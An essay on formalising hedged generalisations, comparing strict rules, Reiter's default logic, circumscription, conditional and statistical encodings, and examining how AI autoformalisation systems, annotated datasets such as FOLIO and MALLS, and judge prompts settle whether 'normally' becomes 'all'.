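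Prakken's *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation* uses a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher and the logician Gerard Vreeswijk. Plausible reasoning, in their sense, draws deductively valid conclusions from uncertain premises. Defeasible reasoning starts from premises everyone accepts and draws conclusions that are rational but not guaranteed. An analyst who says "all price rises reduce sales, I think, so A's sales will fall" is reasoning plausibly. One who says "price rises normally reduce sales, so A's sales will presumably fall" is reasoning defeasibly, and may be quite sure the premise is true.

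The second describes our analyst better, since the analyst knows that some price rises don't reduce sales. The analyst is unsure whether A will be like the 34 or like the six, which is a doubt about the step from the generalisation to A.

People who prefer to keep every step deductive can reply that the doubt about A is just another premise. Hunter gives the example of Sid, who takes the metro on working days if things are normal. "Things are normal" is an explicit assumption. If we learn that Sid is working at home today, we can argue that things are not normal, and this defeats the argument that he will take the metro. No new kind of logic is involved, because the old argument still exists and new information has merely supplied an argument against one of its premises. The price argument would look like this:

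1. If a firm raises its price and conditions are normal, its sales fall.
2. Firm A is about to raise its price.
3. Conditions at firm A are normal.
4. Therefore, firm A's sales will fall (from 1, 2 and 3).

Line 1 is still a universal, but firm B no longer refutes it. B's price rise and steady sales now imply only that conditions at B were not normal. To stop the argument about A, an opponent has to attack line 3. So B defeated the original argument because of its unqualified "all", not because the argument was deductive.

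This is a good reply, but it lets us conclude from the sales figures alone that something was abnormal at B, without saying what. A standardiser who uses this form should therefore say what "normal" covers, or line 1 will be as trivial as a law with an open-ended clause.

### The trouble with turning defaults round

Prakken's main objection is that classical logic lets us infer "if not Q, then not P" from every conditional "if P, then Q", and that this is wrong for claims about what normally happens. Modgil and Prakken give the example of an alarm that usually gives no false alarms. It does not follow that false alarms in the building usually come from some other alarm, because this alarm may be the only one that gives them.

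The same thing can happen in the price records. Of the 40 firms that raised their prices, 34 (85%) lost sales and six kept them. Suppose four other firms left their prices alone and also kept their sales. Then only four of the ten firms that kept their sales (40%) had not raised their prices. So "firms that raise their prices normally lose sales" is well supported, but "firms that keep their sales normally have not raised their prices" is false.

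Classical logic cannot express the difference. Its conditional "if x raised its price, x's sales fell" is true of every firm except those that raised their prices and kept their sales, so it is true of 38 of the 44 firms, or 86%. The contrapositive, "if x's sales did not fall, x did not raise its price", is true of the same 38. Modgil and Prakken argue that this method confuses the probability of lower sales given a price rise with the probability that a conditional is true.

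Adding an exception to a plain universal makes matters worse, because the two together imply that the exceptional case never occurs. Prakken criticises a proposal that encoded "experts are normally truthful, except when they have vested interests" as two classical conditionals: if someone is an expert, they are truthful, and if someone is an expert with vested interests, they are not. Together these imply that no expert has vested interests. Likewise, "all price rises reduce sales" and "price rises for status symbols do not reduce sales" together imply that nobody ever raises the price of a status symbol.

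An explicit normality premise prevents this, but Prakken thinks the underlying problem remains. He imagines that somebody has observed an animal called Tweety and identified it as a penguin, which is an abnormal bird with respect to flying. If we assume that Tweety is a normal bird so that we can apply the default about flying, it follows that Tweety is not a penguin, and therefore that something was wrong with the observation.

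A similar hypothetical case involves prices. Luxury goods are abnormal in how their sales respond to price, and a trade directory lists A's product as a luxury. Anyone who assumes that conditions at A are normal can infer that its product is not a luxury and that the directory is therefore mistaken. This is backwards, because the directory entry was the evidence against normality.

Giving the directory's reliability priority over the assumption about A yields the right answer, but Prakken calls this remedy ad hoc because he sees no general principle behind the priority. The problem does not arise with defeasible rules. The directory entry supports the claim that A sells luxuries, which undercuts the price rule, and the price rule supports no argument against that claim.

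Hunter also describes a simpler logic that may avoid this problem, in which rules can only be applied forwards. There, the assumption that A is normal gives no argument against the directory. But without reversed rules, we can again conclude that John is both married and a bachelor. Prakken raises a similar dilemma for assumption-based argumentation, a related approach in which opponents can attack only premises. Reversed rules bring back the unwanted arguments, but the system may accept contradictory conclusions without them.

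The objection is strongest against contraposing every default. Contraposing a default is sometimes sensible. Modgil and Prakken give the example of detectives who expect to find a suspect's DNA at a crime scene, find none, and conclude that the suspect was presumably not there. They would treat this step as defeasible, and they admit that adding such steps to ASPIC+ is not straightforward.

Phan Minh Dung and Phan Minh Thang have proved that defeasible rules can be translated into strict ones in systems without preferences or a separate stock of premises, but this does not settle the matter. Modgil and Prakken reply that a translation does not make the original redundant. Propositional logic needs only one connective, but nobody would want to write arguments using only that connective. Their 2013 tutorial is fairly even-handed about the practical trade-off. The classical version of the penguin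 example uses a simpler logic, but it needs more preferences and produces many more arguments than one would expect.

Prakken also appeals to his experience with five detailed studies of legal reasoning, three that he carried out and two that he supervised. Attacks on premises never played a significant role in them. When somebody did challenge a premise, the other side almost always defended it with a further defeasible argument. This is useful evidence about law, where rules have recognised exceptions and facts come from witnesses, but weaker evidence about arguments in general, since all five studies came from one field and from researchers who already favoured defeasible rules.

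## How a default encoding lets the generalisation survive

With "normally" in line 1, the forecast about firm A still follows despite firm B, but it is provisional. News about A could overturn it even if everything the analyst said beforehand was correct, which cannot happen in first-order logic.

Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic if new information can make us withdraw a conclusion. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, give the example of a professor who normally drinks an espresso in a campus café after lunch. We can reasonably expect to find her there at one o'clock, until people leaving the building mention a fire alarm. We then no longer expect to find her there today, but we can still believe that she normally has her espresso there.

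### Reiter's default rule

Default logic, one of the more popular systems of this kind, comes from Raymond Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979). In this logic, the price generalisation becomes a rule:

R(x) : F(x) / F(x)

In words, if x raises its price, and a fall in x's sales is consistent with what we know, we conclude that x's sales fall. R(x) is the rule's prerequisite. The F(x) after the colon is its justification, which here only has to be consistent with what we know and needs no evidence. The F(x) after the slash is the conclusion.

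The user supplies such rules together with a list of facts, in this case R(a), R(b) and ¬F(b). A rule with a variable stands for one copy per firm, so A and B each have their own:

- For A, R(a) is a fact and nothing contradicts F(a), so F(a) follows.
- For B, R(b) is a fact, but so is ¬F(b). Since F(b) would contradict it, the rule does not apply.

The answer to Question 1 is therefore a provisional yes. Firm B doesn't change this, because its sales figures block the rule only for B.

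"What we know" has to include the conclusions of other default rules, which makes the definition slightly circular. Reiter deals with this by testing whole sets of beliefs. He starts with a candidate set, applies only the rules whose justifications are consistent with it, and works out everything that follows from the facts. If the result is the same as the candidate set, that set is an extension, meaning an acceptable set of beliefs.

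In the price example, the only extension is the set containing the facts, F(a) and their logical consequences. The facts and their consequences alone are not an extension, because A's copy of the rule passes the check and adds F(a). No set containing F(b) is an extension either, because it would contradict the facts and so imply everything, including ¬F(a) and ¬F(b). No rule would then pass the check, and the procedure would return only the facts.

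Default rules can be applied only forwards, from condition to conclusion. B's steady sales give no reason to doubt that B raised its price. Under the strict rule, B's price rise gave a reason to doubt its finance director's sales figures, but under the default rule it does not.

This restraint has a drawback. Suppose we know that A will either raise its price or halve its advertising, but not which, and that each normally reduces sales. Most people would expect A's sales to fall, but default logic doesn't support that conclusion because we haven't established either prerequisite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* treats this inability to reason by cases as a serious limitation.

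### What can still defeat the forecast

The most direct way to defeat the forecast is to wait for the outcome. If A raises its price and its sales hold up, we add ¬F(a) to the facts and can no longer conclude F(a).

An opponent may also have evidence that A is exceptional, without knowing what its sales will do. Suppose A sells insulin, and let N(x) mean that x's customers cannot do without its product. In ASPIC+ this fact could undercut the argument. In default logic, N(a) does not contradict F(a), so the rule above still applies and the forecast stands. The standardiser has to write the exception into the rule:

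R(x) : F(x) ∧ ¬N(x) / F(x)

Now N(a) makes the justification fail, and neither F(a) nor ¬F(a) follows. If nobody knows whether A's product is a necessity, the rule applies as before, because ¬N(a) only has to be consistent with the facts. The analyst therefore has less to prove than with a universal with the same exception, which would require proof that A's product is not a necessity.

Reiter had claimed that all naturally occurring defaults have the simpler form, in which the justification and the conclusion are the same. Reiter and Criscuolo withdrew this claim for interacting rules in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* (1980). In one of their examples, high-school dropouts are typically adults and adults are typically employed, but it would be wrong to conclude that dropouts are typically employed.

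The price rule can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the standardiser adds that firms whose sales fall normally take in less money. The two rules together lead to the conclusion that A will take in less money, although A will charge more for each item and may well take in more. To prevent this, the standardiser has to add an exception to the rule about takings for firms that have just raised their prices. Such exceptions make the logic harder to work with, and some sets of rules that contain them have no extension.

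### When two rules disagree

Suppose that A sells luxury watches, and that somebody adds a rival default: price rises on luxury goods normally do not reduce sales. With L(x) for "x sells luxury goods", the luxury rule is:

R(x) ∧ L(x) : ¬F(x) / ¬F(x)

Both rules now apply to A, but their conclusions contradict each other. If we use the price rule, we add F(a) to our beliefs, which blocks the luxury rule. Using the luxury rule instead adds ¬F(a) and blocks the price rule. This gives two extensions, one in which A's sales fall and one in which they don't.

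A sceptical reasoner accepts only what is in every extension, and so leaves Question 1 open. A credulous reasoner may pick either extension and believe all of it, so two credulous reasoners with the same facts and rules can give opposite answers.

A priority between the rules breaks the tie. If the luxury rule ranks higher, we apply it first and conclude that A's sales will hold up, which blocks the price rule. If the price rule ranks higher, we conclude that A's sales will fall. The facts and the rules are the same in both cases, so the choice of priority determines the answer to Question 1.

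In *What is a Default Priority?*, Boutilier (1992) objects that users of default logic merely assert such priorities, with nothing in the system to constrain them. The usual principle is specificity, by which a more specific rule overrides a more general one. Poole (1985) gave an early formal account of it in *On the Comparison of Theories*. Every price rise on a luxury good is a price rise, but not the other way round, so the luxury rule should prevail. The corresponding advice in statistics is to use the narrowest group for which there are figures.

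This is a sensible rule of thumb, because the luxury rule includes something the price rule leaves out. But the narrower rule may rest on much weaker evidence. If the records included only two luxury firms, it would be reasonable to give the other 38 some weight. The philosopher John Pollock rejected specificity as a general principle and accepted it only for certain statistical inferences.

Default logic does not apply specificity automatically, but some later systems do. Judea Pearl's System Z, which Boutilier analyses, calculates the ranking from the rules themselves. A rule gets rank 0 if some possible case conforms to it without violating any other rule. An ordinary price rise that reduces sales conforms to the price rule without violating the luxury rule, so the price rule gets rank 0. Any case that conforms to the luxury rule is a price rise after which sales hold up, which violates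 the price rule. The luxury rule therefore gets rank 1 and prevails. Boutilier shows that these ranks can give the wrong priorities in more complicated sets of rules, but his correction does not affect these two.

Specificity can't settle a conflict between two rules when neither rule's group contains the other's. Suppose A sells ordinary goods but its main rival is closing, and firms whose main rivals close normally keep their sales. The group of firms that raise their prices and the group that lose a main rival overlap, but each includes many firms that aren't in the other. Both rules therefore get rank 0, and Question 1 stays open until somebody decides which rule matters more.

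Reiter and Criscuolo discuss two examples of this form and want different answers. They would draw no conclusion about whether a Quaker Republican is a pacifist, since Quakers typically are and Republicans typically aren't. But they would assume that an adult full-time student has no job, even though adults typically are employed and full-time students typically aren't. The difference comes from what they know about students, not from the logic. To get these answers, they add exceptions to both rules in the Quaker example but only to the rule about adults in the student example.

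A standardiser can do the same in the case of the closing rival. If the price rule has an exception for firms whose rivals are closing, A's sales will hold up. If the rule about closing rivals has an exception for firms that raise their prices, A's sales will fall. If both rules have these exceptions, nothing follows about A's sales. None of these versions includes a ranking, so a judge could easily miss that the standardiser has settled the dispute.

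The philosopher John Horty has proposed letting people use further default rules to argue about priorities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one of these rules can reduce another rule's weight until it no longer applies, which also explains undercutting. An opponent can then challenge a specific rule, though someone still has to supply the further rules.

### Writing "normally" as a universal

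The computer scientist John McCarthy kept classical logic and added a predicate for abnormality. Let Ab(x) mean that x is abnormal in how its sales respond to its price. The generalisation becomes:

∀x(R(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → F(x))

This sentence is universal in form, but like the deductive argument with a separate line about normal conditions, it survives the case of firm B, because B counts as abnormal. For A, the sentence implies only that sales will fall if A is not abnormal, and R(a) does not help us decide whether A is abnormal.

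The answer to Question 1 depends on how we treat firms about which we know nothing unusual. If the analyst has to prove that A is normal, the question stays open, perhaps indefinitely. Brewka and colleagues make this point about a similar rule, "professors teach". Before applying it to Professor Jones, we would have to show that Jones is not an exception, such as a department chair, and we usually lack the information. If we may instead assume that A is normal, F(a) follows at once.

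McCarthy's method, called circumscription, makes that assumption for every firm at once by considering only situations in which as few firms as possible are abnormal. Given the facts, B must be abnormal but A need not be, so under circumscription A counts as normal, and it follows that its sales will fall. In *Know your exceptions*, Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024) work through a parallel case of two birds, one of which does not fly. They have to state that the two birds are different individuals, because otherwise the bird in question might be the flightless one.

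The standardiser can easily undercut the argument about an insulin seller in this encoding by adding the sentence that firms selling necessities are abnormal, ∀x(N(x) → Ab(x)).

However, assuming normality everywhere leads to strong conclusions. Delgrande, in *What's in a Default?*, points out that someone who knew nothing about the birds of Madagascar would have to conclude that all of them fly. Likewise, if 20 further firms raise their prices and we know nothing else about them, it follows that all 20 will lose sales. Default logic leads to the same conclusion about any 20 firms on the user's list, because it lets us combine the separate forecasts. But if each firm has an independent 85% chance of losing sales, the chance that all 20 do is only about 4%. A default encoding is therefore more trustworthy for one firm than for a whole industry.

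Because the abnormality sentence is classical, it can also produce the backward inferences that Prakken objected to, whereas Reiter's rules do not. Delgrande gives an example that he regards as fatal. People who get a raise are normally happy, and people who break a leg normally aren't. If we know only that Chris got a raise, circumscription lets us conclude that Chris has not broken a leg. Similarly, an analyst who encoded the rule about closing rivals this way could infer, just from A's plan to raise its price, that A's main rival is not closing.

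### Why no record can refute a default rule

If sales had held up after all 40 recorded price rises, the facts would block 40 copies of Reiter's rule. The copy for a would still apply, and F(a) would still follow. In default logic, a rule that has failed every time supports the forecast as well as one that has succeeded 34 times out of 40.

This is possible because a Reiter default is neither true nor false. Delgrande remarks that default logic, despite its name, is not really a logic of defaults, because it gives no account of when a default is true. The default is a rule that permits a step from R(a) to F(a), much as the rules of chess permit a move. Because it is not a sentence, an opponent cannot assert its negation, no list of sales figures can contradict it, and nobody can pose Question 2 within the system.

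A strict rule can also survive a contrary case, but it does so by casting doubt on the evidence, which a default rule accepts. Besides counterexamples and exceptions, Sacco and colleagues recognise errors, in which the report of the case is wrong. If the price generalisation is a universal premise, B is a counterexample. If it is a strict rule, the system may treat the report about B as an error. If it is a default rule, B is an exception, as is every other contrary case, however many there are.

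The abnormality sentence can be true or false, so an opponent can at least deny it. But 40 contrary cases imply only that 40 firms were abnormal, unless the standardiser defines "abnormal" without reference to sales. For example, if only luxury goods, necessities and the loss of a rival count as abnormal, a firm with none of these that keeps its sales refutes the sentence.

Default logic does not identify bad rules of inference, so "birds drive trucks" works in it as well as "birds fly". A defender could fairly reply that a rule doesn't need to be true, only good, and that people can discard bad rules before they start. To separate the good rules from the bad, *Default reasoning and generics* proposes that a default rule is adequate exactly when the corresponding generic sentence is true. "Birds fly" is true and "birds drive trucks" is false, so only the first gives us a usable rule.

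Question 2 now arises again, but about the English sentence rather than the rule. It also raises the difficulties with generics. "Ducks lay eggs" is true, but anyone who concluded from it that a randomly chosen duck lays eggs would usually be wrong. For the forecast about A, the success rate among similar firms probably matters more than whether the generic sounds true.

### Defaults that can be true or false

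Conditional logics treat a default as a statement. Delgrande and others write the price generalisation as R ⇒ F, which is true if sales fall in the most normal of the possible situations where a firm raises its price. An opponent can assert ¬(R ⇒ F), and Question 2 has a yes or no answer.

Firm B raised its price and kept its sales, but this does not settle the argument, because its situation may not have been among the most normal ones. Delgrande accepts that a default can be true even if no existing case conforms to it. "Birds fly" would still be true, he argues, if people held down every living bird. He compares defaults to simplified scientific statements such as "copper conducts electricity", which a fuller theory would explain along with their exceptions. On this view, evidence about how buyers respond to prices could support or undermine the generalisation, but a count of 34 against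 six is at best indirect evidence.

The logic does not determine which situations are most normal. An analyst and an opponent may agree about every sales figure and still disagree about that. So this encoding lets them argue about Question 2 but gives them no method for answering it.

Question 1 needs a further step, because R ⇒ F and R(a) do not guarantee F(a). One method is to assume that A's situation is as normal as the facts allow. Delgrande prefers to ask whether anything known about A is relevant. We expect copper wire to conduct electricity even if it is bent, but not if it is under water. Similarly, the colour of A's delivery vans should not affect the forecast, but the closure of its main rival should. He only outlines this method, and a full theory would have to explain what makes a fact relevant.

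The exact wording of the default matters too. A natural version is "for every firm x, if x raises its price, then normally x's sales fall". Friedman, Halpern and Koller show in *First-Order Conditional Logic Revisited* that this form fails in an earlier logic of Delgrande's. It makes a claim about each firm, including B. If we also believe that B raised its price and kept its sales, then B's sales must both fall and not fall in the most normal situations. No such situations exist, so this single exception makes every default vacuously true, including "price rises normally increase sales", even though the standardiser wrote "normally".

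Friedman and colleagues attribute the problem to confusing a statement about a class with a belief about each member. We can accept that most firms lose sales while knowing that B did not. Delgrande has since proposed a notation that applies the conditional to firms in general, and he too rejects the version that begins with "for every firm".

A statistical threshold is the most direct way to make the generalisation's truth depend on the records. Suppose the standardiser decides that "price rises normally reduce sales" is true if sales fall after at least 80% of price rises. If the 40 records were the whole population, the generalisation would be true with up to eight contrary cases. There are six, so it is true. With a threshold of 90%, it is false, because only four exceptions are allowed. So the choice of threshold can decide Question 2, just as the choice of priority decided Question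 1. If the 40 cases are only a sample, the answer is less certain under either threshold, since the confidence interval of 71% to 93% includes both.

A threshold has the great advantage that bad records can refute the generalisation, but it does not behave like the defaults of conditional logic. If price rises normally reduce sales and normally bring complaints, conditional logics let us infer that they normally do both. But if 85% of price rises reduce sales and 85% bring complaints, as few as 70% may do both. A threshold of 80% would then make both generalisations true but the combined one false.

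Some logicians avoid this by requiring probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the defaults people use fall far short of that. The 85% in the price records does too. Taken literally, this requirement would make both the price generalisation and "birds fly" false.

The statistical encoding also changes the form of the answer to Question 1. The philosopher Henry Kyburg put the hedge in the conclusion, whereas default logic puts it in the inference. The analyst would say that A has about an 85% chance of losing sales, provided A resembles the firms in the records, rather than conclude that A's sales will fall and be ready to withdraw that conclusion. A company deciding how much stock to order will usually find the percentage more useful.

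### The verdicts side by side

Unless a row states otherwise, everyone accepts the 40 records and knows nothing about A except that it is about to raise its price.

| Encoding | Question 1: will A's sales fall? | Question 2: is the generalisation true? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, as an ordinary premise | Open. | No. B refutes it. |
| Universal, as a strict rule, with the facts about B open to challenge | Yes. | Nobody can ask. The facts about B come into doubt instead. |
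| Universal, as a strict rule, with the facts about B beyond challenge | The system contradicts itself until somebody withdraws a fact or the rule. | Nobody can ask inside the system. |
| Universal limited to normal conditions, with a separate premise that A is normal | Yes, as long as that premise stands. | B refutes it only if "normal" has a definition that ignores sales and B meets it. |
| Abnormality predicate, with normality to be proved | Open until somebody proves that A is normal. | As in the row above. |
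| Abnormality predicate, with normality assumed | Presumably yes. | As in the row above. |
| Reiter default | Presumably yes. | Nobody can ask. |
| Reiter default and luxury rule, no priority, A sells luxuries | Open for a sceptical reasoner. A credulous one may choose either answer. | Nobody can ask. |
| The same, with the luxury rule ranked higher | Presumably no. | Nobody can ask. |
| The same, with the price rule ranked higher | Presumably yes. | Nobody can ask. |
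| Conditional about the most normal situations | Presumably yes, if the conditional is true. | It has an answer, but B does not settle it. |
| Statistical threshold | Probably, with a chance of about 85% if A resembles the recorded firms. | Taking the records as the whole population, yes at 80% and no at 90%. |

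## Who makes the choice when an AI system standardises the argument

A person who rewrites the price argument by hand reads the analyst's words and chooses between "all" and "normally". When an AI system does the rewriting, several people share that choice, and most of them never see the argument. A designer picks the language of the output. Annotators write or correct the examples that developers use to train and test the model. Somebody writes the prompt, the model writes line 1, and a reviewer may check it. In some systems, the analyst can also say what the sentence meant.

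### The designer picks a language

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) defines it relative to an informal language, the part of that language that matters for the application, a formal language, and a standard for when two expressions mean the same. The system's designer chooses all four. Formal languages can usually express less than ordinary ones, so in practice the standard covers only the aspects of meaning that matter most for the task. If the designer doesn't count exceptions among those aspects, a translation can drop "other things being equal" and still pass as equivalent.

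*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), gives a tighter definition for first-order logic. The system receives a text, possibly with background knowledge, and must produce a formula and an ontology. The ontology consists of the formula's symbols, their meanings in ordinary language, and any background axioms. Given those meanings and axioms, the formula must hold if and only if the text is true.

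The price sentence is hard to formalise to this standard. Suppose the sentence, as the analyst meant it, is true despite firm B. Then ∀x(R(x) → F(x)) is not a correct formalisation, because firm B makes it false. The formula ∃x(R(x) ∧ F(x)) is too weak, since a single price rise that reduced sales would make it true. First-order logic has no built-in quantifier for "normally" and no default rules, so a designer who chooses it rules out a default encoding before anybody reads the sentence.

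McCarthy's abnormality predicate, Ab(x), can avoid this problem, but only if the ontology includes it. According to the survey, most researchers ask the model only for a formula and leave the meanings of its symbols implicit. If nobody says what Ab(x) covers, an opponent can't tell whether firm B is abnormal. In another version of the task, which the survey calls logical translation, the model receives a fixed list of symbols. If R and F are the only predicates on the list, the model cannot add Ab.

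Brunello and colleagues use the sentence "Every student passed some exam" to show how much depends on the symbols. A formula with the single predicate "passed some exam" is correct, but nobody can use it to record which exam a student passed. Similarly, if the vocabulary has no word for abnormal firms, nobody can use it to record that B was one.

Designers still have good reasons to choose first-order logic. Automatic theorem provers can work with it, their reasoning is reliable, and people can inspect the steps. On some logic problems, translating the text into first-order logic and running a prover gives better answers than asking a language model directly. GAAR's strict validity check is a similar choice.

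Other formal languages allow exceptions. In *On Automated Defeasible Reasoning with Controlled Natural Language and Argumentation*, Strass and Wyner (2017) let people write in restricted English, which software translates into strict and defeasible rules. "If Jones is reliable then the gunman has a moustache" becomes a strict rule, and "Usually, a person is reliable" becomes a defeasible one. The writer makes the choice by including or omitting "usually". An analyst who omitted it and wrote "if a firm raises its price then its sales fall" would get a strict rule, perhaps without wanting one.

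The designer still has to decide how the system will treat "usually". Some earlier systems turned "usually, a person is reliable" into the rule that a person is reliable unless the program can prove otherwise. Strass and Wyner give an example with three witnesses where this fails. Jones is unreliable if Paul is reliable, but reliable if Jacob is. No rule can prove that Paul or Jacob is unreliable, so the program has to treat both as reliable. That would make Jones both reliable and unreliable, so the program has no acceptable set of conclusions. Strass and Wyner's own system, which applies as many defeasible rules as it consistently can, has two acceptable outcomes. Either Jones and Jacob are reliable, or only Paul is. So two designers who both provide for "usually" can get different results from the same sentences.

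A designer can also avoid formal logic and use the scheme of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which sorts the parts of an argument by their function. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, built a system on this scheme in which people and language models edit an argument together. In Toulmin's terms, the price argument might look like this:

- **Claim:** Firm A's sales will fall.
- **Grounds:** Firm A is about to raise its price.
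- **Warrant:** Raising a product's price reduces its sales.
- **Backing:** Sales fell after 34 of 40 recorded price rises.
- **Qualifier:** Presumably.
- **Rebuttal:** Unless A's customers cannot do without its product.

The layout makes it natural to treat the forecast as provisional, but somebody still has to word the warrant. The generalisation is the warrant here, and in GroundWork a qualifier can attach only to a claim, so "other things being equal" would have to be written into the warrant's text. A rebuttal can attach to a warrant, so an opponent could at least record the exception for necessities that way. Vink and colleagues acknowledge that their system has limited support for claims that hold only under some further condition, as hedged generalisations often do.

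### Annotators set the precedent

Language models learn to formalise partly from worked examples, and developers judge the models by how well they match such examples. One of the main collections is FOLIO, which took 980 hours to produce (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022). It contains 487 short stories, each with several premises and conclusions labelled "True", "False" or "Unknown". University students and researchers who knew first-order logic wrote a formula for every sentence.

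When a sentence of the form "All As are Bs" seemed doubtful, the annotators narrowed it with words such as "that Dan knows". "All science fiction comes from an imaginative process" became a claim about all the science fiction that Dan knows. They kept some generics, like "Tigers eat other animals", while accepting that these may have exceptions. But their version of first-order logic excluded extensions for time and possibility and had no default rules, so they could not directly mark a generalisation as allowing exceptions.

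The labels depend on whether a generalisation is read as strict or defeasible. One story includes the premises "Moths emerge from cocoons" and "Cerura vinula is a moth", and the official answer to whether *Cerura vinula* emerges from cocoons is "True". That is correct if the first premise covers every moth. Someone who read it as a default would answer "presumably", which is not an option. A small model the researchers had trained on FOLIO answered "Unknown", and this counted as an error.

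For 183 of the stories, annotators started from logical templates such as "All M are P" and looked for English sentences to fit them. Because the universal came first, it can't misrepresent what a speaker meant. But a model that learns to translate from English into logic is trained only on the finished pairs of sentences and formulas. Wherever the annotator left out the word "all", the pair is an example of a bare plural that means "all".

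For another collection, MALLS, the language model GPT-4 took the annotators' place and wrote about 28,000 sentences together with their formulas. Developers have since used these to train other models. If GPT-4 tended to encode general statements as universals, those models could have learned to do the same, although nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), who also wrote the survey, audited both collections in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*. Two reviewers with training in logic checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items, and ambiguous sentences in 17.8% and 51%, respectively.

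The first of these figures counts FOLIO items, each of which is either a single conclusion or a whole story of about six sentences, and one bad sentence is enough to make a story wrong. If each wrong story contained only one bad sentence, about 18% of the individual sentences were wrong, which is still a lot for a reference work. When the team scored three models against the corrected formulas, the models' measured accuracy rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, so they had previously lost marks for not repeating the annotators' mistakes.

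The audit does not tell us how often an annotator wrote "all" for a sentence that meant "normally". The reviewers sorted the common ambiguities into six types:

- "Some pets" may mean at least one pet or at least two.
- "Either … or" may or may not allow both.
- The categories in a list may or may not overlap.
- "If" may also mean "only if".
- "The cube" may or may not imply that there is exactly one cube.
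- "A child has a mother" may be about every child or about one particular child.

The last type is most like the price sentence. When such a sentence expressed a general rule, the reviewers read it as universal. The only alternative they considered was a statement about a particular individual, so they had no option to read the rule as one that "normally" holds.

They did not mean the list to be complete, and could describe other ambiguities in their own words. But their definition of ambiguity makes this one almost impossible to record. Under that definition, a sentence is ambiguous if more than one non-equivalent formula is defensible given a fixed set of symbols. With only R and F, the universal is the only serious candidate for the price sentence, because the default reading has no formula of its own. The sentence is therefore classed as unambiguous, although philosophers have disagreed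 about sentences like it for decades. The designer's choice of formal language thus also affects the check on the annotators' work.

One sentence in MALLS was "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." GPT-4's formula had the condition backwards, so it implied that every relaxing vacation has such scenery and activities. The reviewers were clearly right to reverse it. But the corrected formula implies that every vacation with beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities is relaxing, so a single traveller whose toothache spoils such a vacation refutes it. Someone who wrote the original sentence would be unlikely to accept that as a refutation.

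### Story 380

One of the FOLIO stories that Brunello and colleagues audited opens with the claim that "people in this club who perform in school talent shows often attend" school events and are very engaged with them. The annotators' formula for this sentence, slightly simplified, is:

∀x(Club(x) ∧ PerformsOften(x) → Attends(x) ∧ Engaged(x))

In words, every member of the club who often performs in school talent shows attends school events and is very engaged with them.

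"Often" could describe performing or attending. It could also indicate how many of these people attend, as it does in "tall people are often good at basketball", and on that reading the sentence itself allows for exceptions. The annotators attached "often" to performing. A later sentence in the story supports their reading, because it refers to people who "perform in school talent shows often".

The phrase "people in this club who …" has no quantifying word, but the annotators made it a universal. Another sentence in the story begins with "All people in this club", and its formula has the same form, so the formulas no longer show which sentences contained "all". A member who performs every month but never goes to a school event is a counterexample to the formula for the first sentence, but under a default encoding she could be an exception.

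The reviewers checked this story closely. They corrected misspelt symbols, restored a missing bracket, replaced an exclusive "or" with an inclusive one and added a condition that the original had left out. They also flagged the story as ambiguous, but only because of an "either … or". They did not change the universal or mention the other ways of reading "often".

The author probably wanted the universal here. FOLIO's stories are puzzles with definite answers, and a claim about one club is easier to accept without exceptions than a claim about people in general. The convention becomes risky when developers apply it to real arguments, because a speaker who leaves out "all" often does so for good reason.

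### What the prompt leaves to the model

The prompt writer can decide how much a lost hedge matters. For the audit, Brunello and colleagues used language models to judge whether formulas were correct. In one prompt, they explained that the symbols may be too limited to express the whole sentence, and instructed the model to accept a formula if it is the "best possible approximation". This is fair to annotators who had to work with a limited language. But with this instruction, a model given only R and F should approve the universal for the price sentence, since no closer formula is available.

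The researchers took the list of symbols from the formulas, so an annotator who wrote a plain universal also excluded, probably without thinking about it, any symbol that could be used to weaken it.

They also tried more sceptical prompts. One told the model to answer "?" instead of "yes" or "no" if it had any doubt about the interpretation. Another told it to assume that the formula was wrong and search for errors such as a wrong quantifier. With the best of the three models, both prompts were significantly worse than the neutral ones at directing human reviewers to the items that needed correcting. Someone tuning a prompt on these data would therefore drop the two versions that seem most likely to question an "all".

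First-order logic, a fixed vocabulary and a prompt of this kind leave the model almost no choice about strictness. It has far more choice when the output is in English. *An LLM-based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model finds the premises and conclusion of a text, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and adds unstated premises. The result is a diagram showing which statements support or attack others. The diagram has a special symbol for undercutting, so an opponent could easily add firm A's insulin customers to a diagram of the price argument. Whether line 1 begins with "all" depends on how the model words it.

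In one example, a speaker argues that a teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail would leave and the college board doesn't want to lose their fees. The model added a premise the speaker had not stated: if the board does not want to lose this revenue, it will take measures to stop those students failing. The new premise has no "probably" in it, although a board might well care about fees and still leave marking to the teachers.

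Two annotators rated the added premises 2.86 out of 3 on average. They judged whether premises were adequate, missing or redundant, but did not rate strictness separately. When an annotator compared the system's basic components with the diagrams in a textbook, the researchers deliberately ignored changes in modal verbs, such as "may" and "must", because they considered these irrelevant to the argument's content. That is reasonable for many purposes, but the change from "a price rise may reduce sales" to "a price rise will reduce sales" determines whether firm B is a problem for the analyst.

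The model's choice may also vary between runs. Pirozelli and colleagues noticed considerable variation in the diagrams when they ran their system repeatedly. Mensfelt and colleagues' definition of autoformalisation explicitly allows a system to give the same text different translations, which need not be equivalent. Two judges could therefore receive the price argument from the same prompt with "all" on one sheet and "normally" on the other. Experiments on how models interpret generalisations could show which wording a model tends to use.

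### Would a reviewer notice?

Software can reliably check a formula's grammar, but the survey describes checking its meaning as an open challenge. Mensfelt and colleagues think a fully formal check of meaning is impossible in principle, because the intended meaning of ordinary language is itself informal.

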